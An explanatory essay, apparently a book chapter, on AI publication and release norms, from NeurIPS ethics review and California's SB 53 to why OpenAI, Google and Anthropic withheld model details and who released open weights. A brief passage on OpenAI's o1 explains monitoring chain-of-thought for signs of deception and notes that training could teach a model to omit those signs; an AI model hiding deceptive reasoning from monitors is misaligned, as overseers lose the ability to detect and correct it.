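The response rate was low, and researchers who cared about ethics may have been more likely to reply. Some respondents may have favoured review without wanting reviewers to be able to block a paper. Respondents trusted scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest more than they trusted most technology companies, so they might have accepted review by a scientific body more readily than review by a company.

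Newer surveys are larger but provide less evidence about researchers' views on publication. University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in summer 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses 3,718 answers about what worried researchers most. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. That category includes students relying too much on chatbots as well as criminal use, so it cannot show how many researchers would support withholding a model.

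### Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI, the association whose work Salesforce had drawn on when it released CTRL, spent about two years consulting researchers on how to publish responsibly. It held small discussions, a workshop with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and another at NeurIPS 2020. It also studied how biologists and computer security researchers handle dangerous results.

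The participants disagreed about nearly everything. Some thought that scientists should focus on scientific progress and leave the consequences to others. Some felt responsible for the consequences but did not know what to do about them. Even those who wanted to prevent harm disagreed about how much openness to give up to do so.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) therefore concentrates on procedure. It makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

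| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report a paper's purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power used; make discussing consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences early in a project; commend staff who point out harmful ones |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors have considered the consequences; set up a separate review for risky papers |

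The amount of computing power matters because it indicates who could afford to build a similar model. Researchers who make a small improvement could cite an earlier discussion of the risks, but those who make a breakthrough should write their own.

Under the two recommendations for conferences, ordinary reviewers would grade how well authors discussed their work's risks, and a separate panel from several disciplines would decide whether the work was too risky to publish in full. The roles are separate because authors would learn to hide risks if conferences rejected papers for admitting them. The panel could ask for cuts, a staged release or restricted access to the code before considering rejection.

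Partnership on AI did not say which results were too dangerous to publish. It suggested the field might develop risk levels, like laboratory biosafety levels, or an advisory body modelled on the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. That board's record is weak support for copying it. It once advised scientists to remove parts of their research on bird flu, then changed its mind after they revised the manuscript, so nobody found out whether they would have followed the original advice.

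### The NeurIPS impact statements

NeurIPS went further than Partnership on AI could, because researchers wanted their papers accepted there. In early 2020 it required every submission to include a statement on the work's broader impact, both good and bad. The conference also warned in its call for papers, which Ofer quoted on the forum LessWrong, that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

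Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, but a poor impact statement alone was not grounds for rejection. The organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets.

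Prunkl and colleagues saw advantages in the requirement, since researchers know the technical limits of their own work and an early warning gives policymakers more time. But they worried that researchers with no training in social science would write shallow statements and treat ethics as a formality. Authors write the statement when they submit, usually after they have finished the research. Many have also posted a preprint by then, so rejecting the paper affects their careers more than the public's access to the method.

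The statements were mostly short. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 from the accepted papers and found that:

- the average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable"
- about 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work
- the opt-out rate was 25% in theory but only 2% in applications
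- authors used words related to "positive" more often than words related to "negative", by 4.6 to 3.6 per statement

OpenAI wrote the longest statement, 4,337 words, for its paper on GPT-3, and it did not release the model's weights. The rule required authors to discuss harm but let them decide what to release.

In 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. The checklist includes a question on whether the authors discussed possible negative effects on society.

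The organisers kept and expanded the ethics review, recruiting 105 ethics reviewers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that the organisers described the review's purpose as "educational, not prohibitive". Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. The main conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which met their conditions. A separate track for datasets rejected one more, partly for ethical reasons.

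A test that year showed that reviewers agreed little about what to flag. The conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so agreement was low but better than chance. Late in the process, the organisers searched for keywords and found papers on face generation, voice generation and surveillance that nobody had flagged.

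In 2022 NeurIPS confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions. Four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or acceptance with conditions.

The checklist is still compulsory. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) says that models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. It also asks authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, which may include the weights, but it does not say whether safeguards or reproducibility should take priority if they conflict. NeurIPS also told prospective ethics reviewers in 2026 that the main reviewers alone decide which papers to accept, and that the conference rejects papers for breaking its ethics code only in rare cases of gross violation.

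### A proposed review board and a set of company principles

By 2022 the argument had moved from papers to "foundation models", large models that people adapt to many tasks. At one end of the range of developers' policies, Meta and EleutherAI released their models broadly. At the other end, Google and DeepMind published papers about their largest models but did not release the models.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*, argued that each developer should not make this choice alone. One careless release could harm everyone, and companies that worked separately would each have to discover the same problems. They proposed a review board for outside researchers who wanted access to a model. It would work as follows:

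1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the type of access needed and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three board members review it, including one from the developer.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or delay.
5. The developer decides, and the public can see if it has gone against the board's advice.

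Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would develop from many such decisions, as case law does, so that the field would not have to agree on general principles first. This approach would also have replaced the separate agreements that OpenAI had negotiated with its four university partners for GPT-2. But the board would have dealt only with research access, and its only sanction would have been embarrassment. In early 2023 the field still had no standards body or regular forum for discussing releases.

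Two weeks after that proposal, on 2 June 2022, three companies that sold language models published a joint statement. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) gives the text that it agreed with Cohere and AI21 Labs. The companies recommended that providers:

- publish rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce them with filters, usage limits and monitoring
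- test models for harmful behaviour and document known weaknesses
- seek advice from people with varied backgrounds, and treat the workers who review a model's outputs decently
- publish what they learn about safety and misuse

The statement asks companies to be open about what goes wrong with a model, but not about how they built it. The three companies based the principles on their experience providing models through an API. They hoped the advice would also help developers who release weights, though those developers could not use measures such as usage limits and monitoring.

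Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent comments supporting the statement. Neither Meta nor EleutherAI appears among the supporters, so the agreement was mostly among companies that already controlled access to their models. Liang also welcomed the statement, but said academics and civil society needed to help write more detailed norms, because the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result.

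An episode that same month showed that public blame was the main sanction researchers had against someone who ignored their expectations. Yannic Kilcher had trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there without saying that a machine had written them. By 5 July, 360 people, including Yoshua Bengio, had signed a statement condemning this. They accepted that a researcher might have good reason to train such a model, for instance to detect hate speech, but objected to how Kilcher had used it.

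### Why no common rule took hold

No organisation could enforce a rule on everyone. Partnership on AI could advise its members, and a conference could reject papers, but neither could stop a laboratory from putting a model online. When journals wrote ethical guidelines for stem cell research, they followed advice from an international society of stem cell researchers, but Partnership on AI points out that AI had no comparable consensus on risk for publishers to adopt.

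Reviewers also find it difficult to enforce a standard their field has not agreed on. Prunkl and colleagues give an example from computer networking. In 2015 the SIGCOMM conference received a paper on internet censorship whose authors had, without permission, used thousands of people's web browsers to test which sites were blocked. After long debate, the committee published it with a note at the top about the ethical controversy.

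AI researchers can also choose among many conferences, journals and workshops, each with its own policy. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* describes how such policies could clash. A team might decide that its training data is too dangerous to publish, and a conference that requires all data to be public might then reject the paper. A funder might make the same demand halfway through a project. A young researcher might avoid an employer that reviews research for risk, because publishing everything is better for a career.

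Companies could avoid conference rules simply by not submitting papers. About 38% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020 had at least one author from industry, but a company can also announce a model on its own website without conference review, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Conference rules therefore have the least effect on companies that no longer need academic recognition.

Competition also discouraged restraint, since a rival could launch first while a company worked on safeguards. Partnership on AI shared the worry that companies would use safety as an excuse for secrecy. A norm that allows secrecy for safety reasons is much harder to apply than one that calls for publication. Anyone can see whether researchers have published, but outsiders would need to see the secret work to judge whether safety was the real reason for withholding it.

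### What the law now requires

Unlike conference rules, laws apply to companies whether or not they submit papers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required disclosures from providers of new general-purpose models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
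| What they tell the public | A summary of the content used for training | A report on each new model; from the larger companies, also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| What they tell officials | Design, training method, data and computing power, on request; serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents; from the larger companies, also summaries of the risks of using models internally |
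| What they may keep from the public | Weights, code, the data itself and most technical details | Weights, code, data and training methods |

The EU law gives officials access to much of the information that a detailed research paper would once have made public. A provider must record the model's architecture, number of parameters, how it was trained and how much computing power this took, and give the record to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Businesses that build products on the model get separate documents explaining what it can and cannot do.

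The training summary is public. In its template, the Commission asks providers to name the large public datasets they used and the websites from which they collected the most text and images. For most companies, these are the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Providers can describe privately licensed data in general terms. The summary may show a copyright owner that a company copied a particular website, but it isn't detailed enough for a researcher to rebuild the dataset.

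Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documents for officials and business customers, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. All of them must still publish the training summary. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law mainly covers catastrophes, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses the risk of such incidents, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

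This makes part of a voluntary practice mandatory. A company that breaks its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. But each company writes its own framework, so the law does not set a common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

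To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, companies may also redact parts of the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

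## Why did the leading companies stop describing their models?

The largest AI companies stopped publishing much of what researchers wanted to know before any law required disclosure. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 but would not disclose even the size of GPT-4 in 2023. Google began holding back papers that year. The companies often cited safety and competition together, so outsiders have to judge their motives from what they withheld, when they withheld it and what their staff said about it.

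### OpenAI turns to investors

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, according to tax filings described by AI Business (2019). On 11 March 2019, less than a month after holding back GPT-2, it announced a for-profit arm called OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control.

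The for-profit arm also let OpenAI offer its employees something like shares in a start-up. In 2015 OpenAI had paid researchers much less than Facebook offered, and the freedom to publish made up part of the difference. Employees with a financial stake benefit if the company stays ahead of its rivals, so publishing a valuable method may cost them money.

OpenAI did not yet plan to sell products, and it hoped to build safe AGI before working out how to pay investors. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI launched its first commercial product eleven months later.

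Brockman saw no conflict between the partnership and OpenAI's founding philosophy. He told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and that licensing would pay for its work on AGI. As he described it, the partnership did not force OpenAI to keep any particular model secret. But few companies would pay to license something they could download for free, so OpenAI now had a financial reason to withhold any model it might want to license.

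### Karen Hao's 2020 report

In February 2020, MIT Technology Review published the journalist Karen Hao's *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), which drew on three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews. Hao concluded that competitiveness and the pressure to raise money had eroded the company's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration.

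*OpenAI Under Fire*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of her article, reports that OpenAI kept some projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press. In 2016, by contrast, OpenAI had given outsiders full access to Gym, its software for testing learning programs.

Many of the people Hao interviewed insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation. Readers could not judge how much those people knew, although their fear is some evidence of secrecy. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of a leading scientific society for AI, thought the article had the tone of a hit piece but revealed nothing to justify that tone.

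Most technology companies have similar confidentiality rules, and universities also keep unfinished work private. They were more notable at OpenAI because it had told regulators that it wanted to share its plans "along the way". Hao also found that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). The Charter had predicted that safety concerns would reduce publishing, so an employee who kept quiet might have been following the company's stated principles as well as protecting its business.

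### GPT-3: a detailed paper and a paid service

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in May 2020. The paper describes eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gives the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the weights) for each. It lists the sources of the training text and how heavily OpenAI used each one. It also discloses that a programming error left some test questions in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

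A well-funded laboratory could learn a great deal from this paper, but OpenAI did not release the weights. On 11 June it offered access through an API instead, at first only to customers it had approved. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models:

- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used the weights.
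- OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

OpenAI openly gave money as its first reason. Its safety reason was also genuine, in that it used the control the API gave it. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and reported in 2022 that it had stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse.

OpenAI's reasons of cost and safety apply much better to the largest GPT-3 model than to the rest of the family, and they were weak for the four smallest versions, which had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. OpenAI had already released versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters and reported no strong evidence of misuse, and many laboratories could have run models of that size. The commercial reason still applied to the small models, because OpenAI also sold access to smaller models through the API.

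OpenAI's rivals had no common policy at the time. Google had released the weights of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, in 2019. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020 but did not let the public download it. So OpenAI was not following an industry-wide move to secrecy. Its GPT-3 paper was still as informative as most academic work.

### Microsoft's licence

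In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for use in its own products. OpenAI (2020) announced the same deal without using the word "exclusive" and said it would not affect API customers. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted that other companies could still use the model through the API.

A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that the company's exclusive licence gave it unique access to GPT-3's underlying code. API customers did not have this access.

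Neither company presented the deal as a safety measure, though safety might justify giving the model to a single trusted partner. Microsoft wrote about new products for its customers and said it wanted to make the AI platform "available to everyone". It meant access to services, which is also what OpenAI now means by "open".

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a short description on its website and no research paper. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a long document, the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which covered the model's test results but not how it worked. The report attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

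| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with the size of each part | "Transformer-style" |
| Training data | Five sources, with the amount and share of each | Public data, such as internet text, and licensed data |
| Training method | Batch sizes, learning rates and other settings | Text prediction, then learning from human feedback; no settings |
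| Hardware | Nvidia V100 processors in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Computing power for training | Published for each model | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI did describe one technical achievement, which was predicting how well GPT-4 would do from much smaller models. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the model's final prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants. OpenAI estimated the constants from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the result matched GPT-4's actual error closely. But it left the constants out of the report. In the accompanying chart it set GPT-4's computing power to 1, so readers could see how much less the smaller models had used, but not the actual amounts.

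Outside researchers had to guess at the rest. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the GPT-4 report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture. It estimates that a single network of the size it considered would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. It therefore speculates that GPT-4 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each token.

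Ben Schmidt of the start-up Nomic AI objected in The Verge that outsiders could not see what data OpenAI had used. Someone who knows what a model was trained on can better predict where it will fail, which matters for safety. Fortune (2023) reported that Anton Wiehe, a co-founder of the German start-up AdaLab, suggested asking OpenAI whether it would consider changing its name.

OpenAI had answers to some of this criticism. It published a system card, a document on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, and released the software it used for testing. It also planned to give more technical details to selected outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. If safety had been the only concern, giving the details to trusted outsiders could have addressed it. But OpenAI set no date for sharing them and did not name the outsiders.

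OpenAI certainly faced competition when it launched GPT-4. Google had announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and Microsoft had already built GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online a few weeks before the launch, giving other developers a strong model to build on. When OpenAI described GPT-3, few people knew how to sell the technology, but by the time of GPT-4 the company was protecting one of the most popular products in the industry.

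### Sutskever's two explanations

The day after the launch, The Verge published an interview with Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Asked why the company had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing made no sense if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, and that he expected everyone to find this obvious within a few years. His answer suggested a change of mind, but he had privately told his co-founders in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open.

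The next month, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked Sutskever whether this reasoning had really led OpenAI to close its models, or whether it had needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that AI was not yet capable enough for safety to drive the decision, and that the field was in "the competitive phase". He expected safety to become the obvious reason later, once a model could, for example, set up and run a biological laboratory by itself.

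This is the strongest direct evidence about OpenAI's motives in 2023. Sutskever helped lead the company, and he gave a less flattering explanation than the one the interviewer had offered him. He was mainly discussing whether to release models rather than how much to publish about them. But a description is less useful to an attacker than the weights, so if safety did not yet require OpenAI to withhold its models, it probably did not require secrecy about their size either.

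A year later, in a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) likewise wrote that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". It cited its own study, which had found that GPT-4 added no significant risk of biological attacks. It nevertheless defended keeping its best models on its own servers. OpenAI and Microsoft had recently disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers.

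That is a good argument for withholding weights, whether or not GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI could have cut off the hackers just as easily if it had published GPT-4's architecture and a list of its training data.

### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary and kept the full text private, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model.

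OpenAI's safety argument for hiding the model's reasoning was more specific than the one for GPT-4. OpenAI hoped to find signs of deception or other bad behaviour by reading the reasoning. Training the model to keep its reasoning polite and acceptable might teach it to leave out those signs. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the reasoning untrained, but did not want to show users any offensive or dangerous material it might contain.

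Competitors could also have trained their own models on the full text, a technique called distillation, and so acquired some of o1's ability to reason without working out how OpenAI had produced it. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for withholding the text.

Safety could justify hiding the raw text from the general public, but not from every independent researcher who wanted to check whether monitoring worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, released a reasoning model that showed users its chain of thought. Within weeks OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries for one of its own models. It still withheld the raw text, a policy that both safety and competition supported.

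### Google's publish-after-product rule

Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019 by the time ChatGPT caught it off guard. Early in 2023, it told its researchers that they could publish papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes this account to the Washington Post, whose sources were familiar with the meeting where Google announced the rule. According to the Post, Jeff Dean made the announcement. He had signed the boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence* five years earlier.

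Google stopped describing its models partly because it worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The worry was reasonable, since every GPT model uses the Transformer, which Google had introduced in a paper.

Google's rule depended on whether the company had used a finding in a product, not on how dangerous the finding was. Under such a rule, Google could publish a risky method once it had launched a product that used it, but would have to delay a harmless method it had not yet used. Safety therefore does not explain the rule, although Google could still have reviewed individual papers for risk.

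In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it even harder to publish research. Seven current and former researchers described stricter vetting and more layers of approval to the newspaper. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. One researcher could not imagine Google publishing the Transformer paper under the new rules.

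Some of the former staff said that managers were most reluctant to publish findings that competitors could use or that made Gemini look worse than other models. Withholding findings to keep them from competitors does not improve safety, and hiding a weakness in Gemini may reduce it, because users need to know where a model fails.

Google replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the laboratory said it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes spared researchers from working on papers the company would never approve. Both sides could be right, since a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers on medicine, mathematics and theory while holding back the few that explain its best language model. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti in 2024 that large companies still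 published many papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked.

### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, was more cautious about publishing from the start. In a March 2023 statement of its views, it divided its research into work that makes AI more capable and work that makes AI safer. It said it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It had trained an early version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it.

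This resembles Bostrom's argument that sharing methods can bring more groups into a race. It applies to efficient training methods that nobody could use directly in an attack, so it gives a safety reason to keep such technical details secret, which an argument about misuse does not.

By February 2024 Anthropic was also giving a commercial reason. Albergotti reports that it remained committed to publishing all of its safety research but held back findings on capabilities "for competitive purposes". He does not quote anyone at the company saying this, so the wording may be his own.

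Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a chatbot before OpenAI did by holding Claude back, which is some evidence that it meant what it had said. After it began selling Claude in March 2023, it had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its methods private, and its publication record alone could no longer show which mattered more. Its products also complicate the safety argument, because releasing better models encourages competitors to work faster, even if the company never explains how it built them.

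### Costs, staff and lawsuits

The rising cost of building models gave companies another reason for secrecy. Two students had copied GPT-2 with donated computing power, but hardly any university could afford to rebuild the leading models of 2023. Publishing full instructions would therefore have helped mainly a few wealthy competitors. Developers also had to recover more money from their customers.

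Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether the company planned to publish its discoveries. He writes that the executive looked at him as though he were crazy.

Methods are harder for companies to keep secret than weights, because employees know the methods and can leave. "Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, and all of them had left Google by the end of 2023. Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI, and Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees who leave must still protect trade secrets, but they take their general knowledge and judgement with them.

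Secrecy about methods therefore probably gives a company a temporary lead. That lead may be very valuable when companies release new models every few months. Its value for safety depends on whether the company uses the extra time to make its systems safer.

Lawsuits gave companies a further reason to hide their training data. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI named two collections of books from the internet, Books1 and Books2, which together supplied 16% of the training mix. Authors who sued OpenAI in June 2023 used this disclosure to argue that the company had copied their books without permission, but they had no comparable list for GPT-4.

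Fox Business names copyright liability as a possible reason for companies to share less. In November 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub over an AI tool trained on public code. OpenAI did not give legal risk as a reason in the GPT-4 report, so the link is an inference, though a plausible one. The sums at stake are large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

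### How much of the secrecy could safety explain?

Safety and competition would lead a company to withhold somewhat different things:

| Information | Use to someone planning an attack | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | High; the attacker can remove safeguards and run the model in private | High |
| Size and computing power | Very low | Moderate; shows how much to spend |
| List of training data | Low, unless it points to dangerous material | High; also useful to copyright owners |
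| Training method | Low for most attackers, who cannot afford to use it | Very high |
| Raw chain of thought | Moderate; may contain material that the final answer leaves out | High; can be used for training |

If the companies had been worried only about misuse, they could have withheld weights and dangerous data and published most of the rest, as OpenAI nearly did with GPT-3. With GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld the details that mattered mainly to competitors.

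The best safety argument for this additional secrecy is Bostrom's point that published methods help the few rich groups most likely to race one another. OpenAI took the risk of a race seriously enough to consult forecasters before it launched GPT-4. According to the system card, the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the pressure on others to speed up.

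OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training it. It used much of that time for safety testing but did not adopt the proposed further delay of six months. A company worried mainly about a race would have had reason both to launch later and to disclose less. OpenAI disclosed less, which also protected its business, but a longer delay would have cost it sales. This suggests that safety concerns affected what OpenAI published mostly where they agreed with its commercial interests. Its concern may still have been sincere, since it may have thought that the public would benefit from using GPT-4 sooner.

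The safety argument for secrecy has become stronger since 2023. In 2025 OpenAI began treating some of its systems as highly capable in biology, much as Sutskever had predicted, and publishing detailed methods could help others build similar systems. A company may have adopted secrecy for competitive reasons in 2023 and have good safety reasons to continue it now. But safety does not justify everything the companies keep private, such as results that make a product look bad.

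Motives are even harder to separate when a company decides to release weights. In April 2025, as OpenAI was preparing the model that became GPT-OSS, Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI could not afford to release an open model that competed with its paid ones. OpenAI also could not release a model that would be dangerous if misused. A model well behind its best products would satisfy both conditions, so releasing a weaker model does not show which concern mattered more to OpenAI.

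## Who kept releasing models openly?

While OpenAI and Google were closing their language models, volunteers, academics, start-ups and Meta published the weights of theirs. From 2025, Chinese companies released most of the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI also released two in 2025. These developers differed widely in how much they shared and why.

### EleutherAI and BLOOM

Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020. It began as a Discord server for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in public. In a statement to the US Senate, EleutherAI's Stella Biderman wrote that the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on the model's abilities, limits and biases.

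Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recount in *EleutherAI* that most of the group's early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join, read the discussions and volunteer, while companies donated computing power. At the end of 2020 the group released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. It then published a series of models, ending with GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. With 20 billion parameters, this was the largest English language model anyone could download, but only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

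Working in public caused problems for EleutherAI. Volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and other groups sometimes used its ideas without credit. The group considered the risks of its major releases, but it could not do the same for every public conversation.

EleutherAI defended its releases on the grounds that several well-funded organisations had already built similar models. It expected the most dangerous 1% of malicious groups to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought nobody could keep the technology from those groups. This argument is stronger than the usual excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, because the other models already existed. But most of their owners had kept them private, so EleutherAI did help people who could not afford to train one. Its argument depends on the untested assumption that those people would cause little of the total harm.

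In July 2022, BigScience, a project that Hugging Face coordinated, released BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's size with 176 billion parameters. BigScience's researchers trained the model on text in 46 human languages, using a French public supercomputer. Some EleutherAI members contributed. BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat group, so outsiders saw less of the process. It also released BLOOM under a "responsible AI licence", which forbids a list of harmful uses.

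### Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. Google described a rival, Imagen, in May but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Both companies cited the risk of misuse.

Stability AI, a London start-up, officially released the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, after they had leaked. The model grew out of research at a Munich university and the company Runway. It ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and users could switch off its filter for sexual images by editing a few lines of code.

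Five weeks later OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list. It said improvements to its safety systems had made this possible, but the timing suggests that competition was also a reason.

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the list included links to child sexual abuse material, and its publisher withdrew the list. The researchers could discover this because the list was public, whereas outsiders could not check the data behind DALL-E 2. But nobody could recall the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

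### Meta's Llama models

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that banned commercial use. Many people received the files, and about a week later one of them had leaked the weights and somebody had posted a download link on the forum 4chan.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use at no charge. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest competitors, still needed its permission.

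Meta disclosed less about its data as it relaxed the licence. For the first LLaMA, it listed seven sources of training text and the share each supplied. One source included a collection of pirated books from EleutherAI's Pile, and authors cited this when they sued Meta in July 2023. Later that month, Meta described Llama 2's data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) justifies open research by citing the opportunities it creates for everyone and the benefits of collaboration, but Meta released some of the announced models for research only. The following month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also gave business reasons, saying that Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology.

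### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and a paper explaining the training method:

1. The model receives a mathematics or programming problem whose answer a computer can check.
2. It writes several solutions.
3. A program gives each solution a score, mainly for reaching the right answer.
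4. The training algorithm makes the better-than-average solutions more likely and the others less likely.

Over thousands of rounds of training, an early version of the model began to write longer solutions and check its own work, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of either. The paper also described methods that failed. DeepSeek withheld the training data and code, and within days Hugging Face started a project to rebuild them.

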